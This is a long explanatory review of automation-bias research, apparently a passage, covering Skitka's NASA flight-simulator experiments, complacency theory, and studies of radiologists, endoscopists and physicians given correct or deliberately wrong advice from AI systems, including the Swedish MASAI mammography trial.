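*Automation*, Linda Skitka's final report to the US space agency NASA, describes an experiment that measured how well people watched instruments without a computer's help, which the pilots' trials did not measure. Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, and her colleagues gave 80 undergraduates a simplified flying task. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching some gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker.

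Half the students also had an aid that announced these events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned them that the aid could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and map were always accurate. There were 100 events over eight sessions of about eight minutes each. The table gives the average results.

| What the aid did | Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
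|---|---|---|---|
| Gave a correct prompt | 88 | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| Gave no prompt | 6 | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| Gave a wrong instruction | 6 | 3.9 obeyed | No instruction to obey |
| All events | 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to flag, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23% followed all six.

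The aid still raised the total score. On these averages, a correct prompt raised the number of correct responses per event by about 0.13, and a fault in the aid lowered it by about 0.52. If students behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would stop raising the score once it was wrong about 20% of the time. That calculation treats all events as equally important, which they would not be in a real cockpit. The aid also did not free students to do other things better. They followed the target no more accurately than students without it and found the task just as difficult.

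### Crews, training and accountability

Airliners have two pilots, so a second person might catch what the first one misses. Skitka describes an experiment that tested this with 144 students, 48 working alone and the rest in 48 pairs. In each pair, one student followed the target and pressed the buttons. The other helped watch for events and solved multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties.

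The pairs missed as many unannounced events as the students working alone, and obeyed as many wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events, or 31%. If two partners each missed 31% independently, the pair would miss only about 10%. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, though it could easily have failed to detect an improvement of half an event. Skitka mentions research on social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort when sharing a task. The multiplication problems may also have kept the second student from watching. In a parallel study at NASA, professional pilots flying in pairs still showed automation bias, but that study had no solo pilots for comparison.

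The student experiment also compared types of training. One group was told they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and a second group was told they had to. A third group learned about automation bias, including both types of error and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions obeyed, out of 6 |
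|---|---|
| Told they could check | 3.84 |
| Told they must check | 3.31 |
| Taught about automation bias | 2.59 |

Only teaching people about the bias made a statistically reliable difference, cutting commission errors by about a third. People who had this training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" prompt had no detectable effect. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also reported in the published version of the study that the training did not reduce omission errors. This is likely because a wrong instruction gives people an occasion to remember the training, while nothing reminds them of it when the aid misses an event.

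In their 1998 study of pilots, Mosier and colleagues made some participants accountable for their performance, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had reported the same pattern among students and pilots. This is a correlation, and people who feel responsible may be more careful anyway.

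Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found better evidence in another student experiment, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. An employer who judges reviewers by how many documents they review is therefore unlikely to see the same benefit.

### Too much trust, or too little attention

The students in the first experiment underestimated their aid, although the usual explanation for these errors is that people trust machines too much. The aid announced 94% of events, and they thought it announced about 81%. They also correctly recalled that the gauges and map were accurate, so they had no good reason to prefer the aid when the sources disagreed.

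Trust played some part. Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy, or that it let them hand over responsibility for watching, made more errors of both kinds. Skitka is inconsistent about whether students who thought the aid more reliable also made more errors. The correlations in her table imply that they did, but she says the reverse in the text.

Another of her experiments tested whether people dismiss contrary evidence or never look at it. Seventy students imagined flying a twin-engine plane. The computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that the other was failing. The students read 18 versions of the story, which stated how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and decided which engine to shut down in each. They mostly followed the more reliable source and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the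 flying task had probably failed to check the gauges. However, the written exercise made checking very easy, because it put both readings in front of students who had nothing else to do.

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, a 2010 research review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little to notice its failures. It appears mainly when other tasks compete with the monitoring. In the student experiment, the joystick needed constant attention and the gauges seldom did, so it was natural to neglect the gauges once an aid was monitoring them. Each time the neglect does no harm, the person has less reason to check the next time.

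On this account, a person can look at an instrument without taking in what it shows. Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias among experts as well as novices. They concluded that practice does not cure complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The results from the student crews fit this conclusion, since training reduced one kind of error but did not eliminate it.

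The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the cause is too much trust, managers should tell staff how often the system fails. If the cause is attention, they should also remove competing work, allow more time and put the evidence beside the warning. Mosier describes a later study in which pilots under time pressure searched for information less thoroughly and diagnosed problems less accurately. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that the word "over-reliance" can mislead organisations into choosing training or new procedures when these do not address all the causes.

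Trust still matters in the attention account, because it helps determine where people look. In the 2000 accountability experiment, Skitka and her colleagues attributed commission errors partly to participants' failure to consider other information and partly to their belief that the aid had better judgement.

### When it makes sense to check less

Someone with several things to watch should look less often at the ones that rarely fail. Suppose checking an automated result takes 5 minutes and an undetected error takes 600 minutes to repair. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when the chance of an error is above 5/600, or about 0.8%. Each 5-minute check saves an average of 30 minutes of repair if the system is wrong once in 20 times, but only 36 seconds if it is wrong once in 1,000 times.

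Even a sensible schedule of checks will miss some failures. In the student experiment, a gauge returned to its safe range after 10 seconds if nobody responded. A student who glanced at the gauges every 20 seconds would see only half of these failures. The psychologist Neville Moray therefore objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. To prove it, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked and show that the person looked less often.

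Checking less stops being rational when the harm is large enough to outweigh the low chance of failure. If the undetected error in the example wasted 60,000 minutes instead of 600, it would be worth checking even the system that is wrong once in 1,000 times. Checking less also stops being rational when the system has become less reliable, as it may after a software update or in unfamiliar conditions. Someone who rarely checks is unlikely to notice that errors have become more common. A schedule that suits the reviewer, who saves time, also may not suit a passenger or patient, who may suffer the harm.

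Extra checking has drawbacks too. Making the computer fail more often could keep operators alert, but Bainbridge warned that they would then stop trusting it. She cited a study in which operators performed worse with a computer aid because they still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

### From cockpit alerts to written answers

The students were earning course credit in a simulator where nobody could die, so they may have seen little reason to watch the gauges closely. Their aid was also wrong about 12 events in 100, far more often than anyone would accept in an airliner. Real pilots have more reason to be careful, but they also wait much longer between failures, which by Bainbridge's argument makes watching harder. The student results therefore show that an aid can make people less watchful, but they are a poor guide to how often airline pilots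 miss things.

The samples were small for the number of remedies tested. The crew experiment divided its 96 individuals and pairs among 12 combinations of crew, training and prompt, so each combination had only eight. That is too few to show, for example, whether training about automation bias works better for pairs than for individuals.

The aids in these experiments gave short alerts and instructions, which a person could check against a gauge in seconds. A language model may give several paragraphs of reasons for a wrong answer, and checking them can require finding and reading the source documents. A written argument gives the reviewer more places to notice a mistake, but it can also persuade them in a way a warning light cannot. Researchers have since tested remedies on office tasks that are closer to reviewing a language model's output.

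## Radiologists and endoscopists working with AI

Radiologists, like the students with their flight simulator aid, accept some of an AI's wrong suggestions and miss some of the abnormalities it fails to mark. Even so, in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists found more breast cancers with AI than without it. In the experiments on error, radiologists saw far more wrong AI outputs than they would at work, while the trial measured the overall result of using a real system in ordinary screening.

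### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reported an experiment in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard label for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. For each one, they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

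| Radiologists | Number | Correct after a right suggestion | Correct after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Radiologists with an average of more than 15 years' experience still gave mammograms the wrong category more than half the time after a wrong AI suggestion, according to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow suggestions that were too high, an error that can send healthy women for more tests.

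These figures do not show how often AI misleads radiologists in practice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that the AI was simulated, that its error rate was far above that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the answers. A simulated AI also may not make the same mistakes as a real one. Because every mammogram came with a suggestion, the experiment does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone.

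Overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. With 30% of suggestions wrong, the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy is about 62%. If only 1% were wrong and they behaved the same way, it would be about 79%. They might behave differently, though, since people who rarely see an AI fail have less reason to question it. The experiment shows that even radiologists with long experience can be misled by wrong suggestions. The radiologists also went against about a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they were not simply copying the AI.

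AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a later experiment in Milan that used subtler errors. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues asked six breast radiologists to read 200 mammograms three times: alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with those recommendations plus heat maps of the areas the AI had relied on. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the recommendations by one category. Radiologists who saw a shifted recommendation before deciding followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they decided first and saw it afterwards, they changed a correct decision to match it in 33.9% of cases.

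Deciding first therefore gave little protection, although it is common advice. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends it to trainees as the easiest safeguard available. It is still useful if the radiologist writes down the first decision, because a colleague can then examine any disagreement with the AI.

Heat maps seemed to work better, cutting both figures to about 17%. But the radiologists always used the heat maps in their third reading of the same images, so familiarity may explain part of the improvement. The display in Dratsch's experiment also had a heat map, and radiologists still followed wrong suggestions. Pesapane warns that a heat map shows where the AI found something but not why, and can make a wrong assessment more convincing.

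### False alarms on brain scans

Very experienced readers did better in a study of aneurysms, bulges in blood vessels that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without a commercial AI, at least four weeks apart. Three were trainees with a year or less of experience reading brain scans, three were qualified radiologists, and three were specialists in the brain. The AI had actually produced at least one false alarm on ten of the scans, usually by marking a normal feature such as a loop in a vessel.

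The trainees were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely marked spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. With AI, they also recommended follow-up MRI scans for 21 of these false findings, compared with 9 without it. The qualified radiologists were certain in 18 readings without AI and 14 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. The specialists were certain in 19 both times.

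The AI also helped the trainees most. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and 100% with it. All three groups read faster, and the average time per scan fell from 179 seconds to 136.

Three specialists are too few to prove that experts can resist false alarms. The result may differ from that of the mammography experiment because the AI marked a particular vessel, which a specialist could look at and recognise as a harmless loop. A BI-RADS category is a judgement about what a finding means, so a radiologist has to repeat much of the work to refute it. Sánchez similarly argues that marks in images are easier to check than diagnostic conclusions, but no study in that review tested this. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation from October 2026, also found a benefit of experience. Misleading AI output nearly halved the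 accuracy of early-stage trainees on cancers, while trainees who had completed a rotation in breast imaging did as well as before.

Even a small tendency to follow false alarms can be costly when the disease is rare. About 2% of people have a brain aneurysm. Kim and colleagues consider an AI that flags 91.2% of scans with an aneurysm and wrongly flags 16.5% of the others. In 1,000 scans it would raise about 18 true alarms and 162 false ones, so only one alarm in ten would be real. (They put it at one in nine, apparently because they divided the true alarms by the false ones.)

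Radiologists may also act on AI findings they do not believe. Two of the nine said they would feel compelled by the legal risk to recommend follow-up for a finding the AI marked, even if they doubted it. Training radiologists to trust the AI less would not change that pressure.

### Cancers that the AI did not mark

The aneurysm study did not test what happens when the AI misses something. Many of the radiologists in the study assumed that the manufacturer had tuned the software to catch nearly everything and worried little about what it might miss.

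Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested how such omissions affect readers, using a commercial AI. Ten readers from the National Health Service breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI, then again with it six weeks later. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these unaided and 39% with AI.

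The same readers did better with AI on 14 mammograms of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 21% of them unaided and 39% with AI. On one of these images, shown in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area when working alone, but only two did with AI. The AI had marked three places on it, but with low scores of 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Low scores may have reassured the readers, just as the absence of a mark may have reassured them when there was a cancer.

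Eye-tracking data only partly explained the missed cancers. When readers missed a cancer, their eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without it. Pesapane concludes that the readers' visual search had narrowed, but the difference is only about one point every half minute. That seems too small to account for so many missed cancers, and some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

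The researchers filled nearly half the test set with AI errors, and the readers always used AI in the second round, so 32 percentage points is not an estimate of the loss in ordinary screening. The researchers suggest that manufacturers should work harder to avoid missed cancers than false alarms, since readers can dismiss false alarms. This may be right for experienced screeners, but the trainees in the aneurysm study often failed to dismiss false alarms.

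### The prevalence effect

People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. In ordinary Swedish screening, radiologists find cancer in about 5 of every 1,000 women. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour would find one cancer about every four hours. After so many normal images, a reader may stop searching sooner or want stronger evidence before calling something suspicious. Wanting stronger evidence is partly sensible, because a faint shadow is less likely to be cancer when few women have cancer.

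Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how the proportion of cancers in a set of mammograms affects the radiologists who read them. Three radiologists read old mammograms from 379 women who had cancer and 379 who did not, first without AI and then, six weeks later, with it. Nobody told them that half the women had cancer. The researchers also looked up what other radiologists had decided when the same images first came through ordinary screening.

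| Who read the mammograms | Cancers found | Healthy women cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening radiologists | 61% | 98% |
| Study radiologists without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study radiologists with AI | 75% | 86% |

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the study radiologists gradually noticed how many cancers there were and became more willing to call an image suspicious. That probably happened, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In the standard signal detection model, radiologists who could tell cancer from healthy tissue as well as the original ones, but were more willing to call an image suspicious, would have cleared about 94% of the healthy women while finding 81% of the cancers. The study radiologists cleared only 67%. They were different people from the original radiologists, had no earlier images or patient histories, and knew that no real woman would come back for tests because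 of their decision.

With AI, the radiologists' balance between missed cancers and false alarms moved back towards the AI's own. The researchers had set the AI to raise alarms about as readily as an average radiologist does in ordinary screening. After seeing its output, the radiologists withdrew 168 of their individual warnings, about two-thirds of them correctly, and added only 6. In the final decisions, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 that they had missed without it, while false alarms fell from 124 to 53.

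Whether that is an improvement depends on how common cancer is. If the radiologists behaved the same way with 1,000 women, 5 of whom had cancer, they would find about four of the cancers with or without AI. They would recall about 325 healthy women without AI and about 140 with it.

The study did not test reading with AI on a list with few cancers, so applying its findings to ordinary screening is an inference. Where an AI's mistakes are rarer than in these experiments, people looking for them may also catch a smaller share, which would lower the detection rate in the residual-error formula.

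### The Swedish screening trial

European screening programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial compared this double reading with a system in which an AI helped determine how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The trial ran at four sites in southern Sweden and enrolled women between April 2021 and December 2022.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure in which an AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas. The radiologists could see the score from the start, but they had to read the image before switching on the marks. They were instructed to recall women in the highest 1% of risk unless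 the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The table comes from a safety analysis partway through the trial and shows what happened to the women in the AI group. It leaves out 306 women whose mammograms the software could not score.

| Risk score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
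| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

Most attempts to deal with automation bias try to reduce it. Lång and colleagues instead wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI", a deliberate use of the prevalence effect. They expected radiologists to look harder and miss fewer cancers when they knew that the AI's score was high, and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that it was low.

Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) reported the screening results for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women when they used AI and 262 among 52,872 women when they did not. They made 44.2% fewer readings with AI.

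The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, took longer to measure. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. They are often more aggressive, and they include cancers that the radiologists overlooked. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, or 12% fewer with AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the total cases as 82 and 93.

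That difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20%, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not unacceptably worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

Screening found 80.5% of cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. In both groups the radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so finding the extra cancers did not lead to more false alarms.

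The two percentages should be compared with care because the number of known cancers differed between the groups. Doctors diagnosed 420 screening and interval cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other group, though random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other 65 may be cancers that standard screening would have found in the next round. Some may be cancers that would never have harmed the woman, and some of the difference may be due to chance.

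The types of cancer found with AI are fairly reassuring. Hernström and colleagues report that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade in situ cancers, which are the least likely to become dangerous. Finding small invasive cancers earlier may save lives, but, as Sánchez notes, the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

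### How results can improve when readers follow errors

An AI can mislead radiologists about some cancers and still help them find more in total. Suppose it misses 10 of every 100 cancers, and radiologists' success rate on those 10 falls by 32 percentage points, as it did in the study by Taib and colleagues. The radiologists would then miss about three more of those cancers than they would without the AI. To make up for this, the AI's marks would have to raise their success rate on the other 90 by about four points. If the AI missed 30 cancers, its marks would have to raise the rate on the other 70 by about 14 points.

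AI marks on an image can help radiologists focus on lesions. RSNA describes a study in which 12 radiologists read mammograms from 75 women with cancer and 75 without. With AI, they were more accurate overall and spent more time looking at areas with real lesions, but the share of cancers they found did not clearly change.

The Swedish trial also concentrated second readings on the women most likely to have cancer. In the safety analysis, 7% of the women had a score of 10, and this group contained 85% of the cancers that screening found. Screening found only about one cancer for every 5,000 women with scores of 1 to 7, so a radiologist who paid too little attention to this group had few cancers to miss. That figure excludes cancers that both the AI and the radiologist missed, which is why the later count of interval cancers was so important.

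The radiologists did not accept everything the AI flagged. It placed 490 women in the highest 1% of risk, and the radiologists recalled only 189 of them, despite the instruction to recall all but the obvious false alarms. Of the 189 women recalled, 136 had cancer. Recalling all 490 would have added about 300 recalls to the 861 they made in the whole AI group.

The trial tested the marks, the scores and the second reader together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also did not measure how often radiologists followed the AI's mistakes. Other trials have found smaller gains. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a 2026 review, covers a Swedish study in which one radiologist with AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, and a Korean study in which single readers found 13.8% more with AI than without it.

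American hospitals widely adopted an earlier generation of detection software, but studies of hundreds of thousands of women later failed to show the expected benefit, according to Pesapane. Lång and colleagues add that the software increased false alarms. Marking mammograms with software therefore doesn't guarantee better screening, and a hospital with a different AI or less experienced radiologists might not repeat the Swedish result. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists in the Swedish trial had more than five years' experience.

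Lång and colleagues also warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely too much on AI over time. Brady, Allen and colleagues (2024), in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, expect automation bias to be worse where radiologists are tired or in short supply, which are also the places with the strongest reason to adopt AI. During the trial, each radiologist rolled a die before every session to decide whether to read with or without AI, so they all kept practising without help. Many Swedish regions have since begun to use AI in screening, and radiologists there may get much less practice reading without it.

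### Colonoscopies without AI

The only direct evidence on whether doctors lose skill through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which an endoscopist examines the bowel with a camera. The endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark them on the screen during the examination. Endoscopists find more adenomas while the AI is on. In a trial of 685 patients cited by Sánchez, they found at least one adenoma in 54.8% of patients with AI and 40.4% without it. In another trial, of 1,058 patients, the figures were 29.1% and 20.3%.

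In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres that had introduced it into routine work. Sánchez describes how the researchers compared these with colonoscopies from the three months before AI was introduced. The 19 endoscopists, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) in that earlier period. In the three months after AI was introduced, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients examined without it (22.4%).

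The fall of six percentage points was statistically significant and remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. It is consistent with Bainbridge's argument about operators who seldom do the work themselves. Endoscopists who are used to the AI marking the screen may also search less actively without it, even if they could still search as well as before.

However, the study was observational and did not randomly assign patients or endoscopists, so differences between the two groups of patients could explain the result. If doctors tended to use AI for patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients who had ordinary colonoscopies would have had fewer to find. Detection could also have changed with the season or for some unrelated reason.

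Workload is another possible cause. If the centres became busier after they introduced AI, tired or hurried endoscopists might have found fewer adenomas without having lost any skill. The fall from 795 to 648 colonoscopies does not rule this out, because the second number excludes those done with AI.

If the loss is real, its importance depends on how often endoscopists work without AI. Suppose AI raises the share of patients with a detected adenoma by 9 to 14 points when it is on, as in the two trials, and having used it lowers the share by 6 points when it is off. Detection would then improve overall if endoscopists used AI in more than about 30% to 40% of colonoscopies. Patients examined without it, including everyone examined while the software was down, would still be worse off than before.

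Sánchez searched four databases up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured loss of skill after using AI. A stronger study would randomly assign endoscopists to work with or without AI for several months, keep their workloads equal, and then compare how many adenomas each group finds without AI.

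## Doctors given wrong advice by a chatbot or classifier

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, doctors made worse diagnoses when researchers planted errors in some of a chatbot's advice, even though all the doctors had been trained to use AI. In other studies, doctors seemed to resist wrong advice or made too little use of good advice.

### The trial in Pakistan

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors 75 minutes to diagnose six short written cases. Every doctor had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They could use conventional resources and, if they chose, advice from ChatGPT-4o on each case. Half the doctors received sound advice on all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three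 cases.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 and later appeared in *NEJM AI*. According to its registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the errors would be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to spot them.

| Average over all six cases | Sound advice only | Errors in three cases | Adjusted gap |
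|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The adjusted gaps come from a statistical model, so they differ slightly from the results of simple subtraction. The 95% confidence interval for the main gap ran from 8.3 to 19.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation despite the small sample.

Three doctors graded the answers without knowing which advice each participant had received. Under the registered scheme, the best final diagnosis earned 18 points and a reasonable alternative earned 9. Plausible diagnoses, evidence for or against them, and sensible next steps earned at most one point per item. A doctor who reasoned well about the evidence but then adopted the chatbot's wrong diagnosis would still have lost many points.

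### What the 14 points measure

The gap is an average over all six cases, including the three on which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the gap on the other three was about 28 points, and the doctors given flawed advice scored about 62% on them. The true figures could be different, because a doctor who notices one error may start to distrust good advice and do worse on the cases with sound advice too.

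NEJM Clinician, a service that summarises research for doctors, reports that only about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those doctors, the gap between the two groups' consulting doctors on the flawed cases would be about 40 points.

Both groups had access to AI, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. The gap between the groups probably has two causes. Some doctors may have abandoned a correct diagnosis because of wrong advice. Others might have made a wrong diagnosis anyway, and lacked the help that the other group received.

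An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, did include doctors without AI. Among the 58 doctors who completed it, those with GPT-4o scored 71.4% and those without it scored 42.6%. Comparing the two trials cannot settle whether even half-flawed advice is better than none. Doctors given such advice in the later trial scored 73.3%, but that trial may have been easier, since its doctors with sound advice scored 13.5 points more than the GPT-4o users in the earlier one. If doctors without AI would also have scored 13.5 points more, they would have reached about 56%, not far below the estimated 62% on the flawed cases, and both of these estimates are rough.

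There is some evidence that wrong advice can be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions, but incorrect advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

### Whether the source of the error matters

In a reply to the Pakistani trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued that wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source. They argued that doctors' response to AI should depend on how its accuracy compares with their own and whether it makes different mistakes.

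A mislabelled blood sample or a senior colleague's confident mistake can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. Qazi and colleagues did not present the same errors to any doctors as a colleague's advice, so their trial does not show that doctors are more easily misled by AI than by other sources.

An example shows why relative accuracy matters. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases and a doctor in 80, and their mistakes are independent. Only the AI is right in 18 cases, and only the doctor is right in 8. In the other 74, both are right or both are wrong. A doctor who always defers to the AI gets 90 right. To do better, the doctor has to correct the AI in some of the 8 cases and wrongly overrule it in fewer of the 18. If the doctor instead makes all of the AI's mistakes and ten more, overruling it never helps, because the doctor is never right when the AI is wrong.

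Doctors and AI systems seem to share many mistakes. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but showed its suggestions in only some of them. When its leading suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (56.9%) if the doctor could see it, and in 19 of 47 (40.4%) if not.

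Doctors went wrong in more than half of these consultations, but the second figure suggests that many of them would have made the same mistake without the AI. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a large effect. The researchers had also chosen difficult cases, on which doctors and AI are more likely to go wrong together. Overall, the AI helped. The adjusted share of consultations in which the doctor's list of up to three diagnoses included the correct one rose from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

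The reply is less convincing about the errors in Qazi's trial. The researchers designed them so that trained doctors could spot them, and the doctors could consult other resources. A doctor who knows enough to reject a piece of advice should reject it, however accurate the adviser usually is.

The reply also makes human oversight look like a weaker safeguard, because if doctors should normally defer to a much more accurate AI, their approval offers little protection when it is wrong. In the earlier Pakistani trial, GPT-4o working alone scored 11.5 points higher than the doctors who used it. Yet doctors outperformed the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university where Qazi works. He said these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI seemed to have missed. A reviewer who could recognise such cases would add a great deal, but nobody had told the doctors which ones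 they were.

### Traffic lights from other AI models

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested one way to give doctors that information (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 2026). Seventy-two doctors with AI training each assessed six vignettes with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, both groups received advice with planted errors in three of the vignettes. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and a numerical rating and a traffic light for each piece of advice.

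The ratings came from three language models, which the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences lists as Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so the model that supplied the advice also helped rate it. Each model gave a confidence rating, and the average determined the colour of the light. It was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green only at 100%. One low rating could therefore turn the light red. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 90%, two ratings of 100% and one of 60% would give a red light, because they average about 87%.

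Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 points more than those who saw only the advice (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is a useful gain from something a hospital could add to a screen, but the interval includes very small benefits. It is also unclear how much the cues reduced the harm from wrong advice, because no group in this trial had entirely correct advice. Some of the gain may have come from cases where the advice was correct and a reassuring rating encouraged doctors to accept it. Doctors saw the accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so we cannot separate their effects.

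The remedy for one AI's errors was therefore to have more AI check it. This could work well for planted errors, because if ChatGPT's original advice was correct and the researchers then altered it, other models, and even ChatGPT itself, might easily detect the change. Errors that a model makes itself may be harder to detect, because other models may share them, as they did on *ClinEdge*. The doctor could then see a high rating beside a wrong diagnosis and have even less reason to question it. A better test would use ChatGPT's own errors.

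### A false label that seemed to come true

Doctors who do not spot an error in advance might still learn from what happens to their patients. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments. The doctors imagined treating a rare, fictitious disease with an unproven drug. They saw 60 patients one at a time. An AI had supposedly labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether that patient had recovered.

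The labels were unrelated to recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug. After the last patient, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating was the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

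| Experiment | AI's label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug (105 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| Working drug (105 doctors) | Less sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug (118 doctors) | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| Useless drug (118 doctors) | Less sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

In both experiments, the doctors treated "highly sensitive" patients much more often and believed the drug worked better for them. They also thought the useless drug was fairly effective for everyone.

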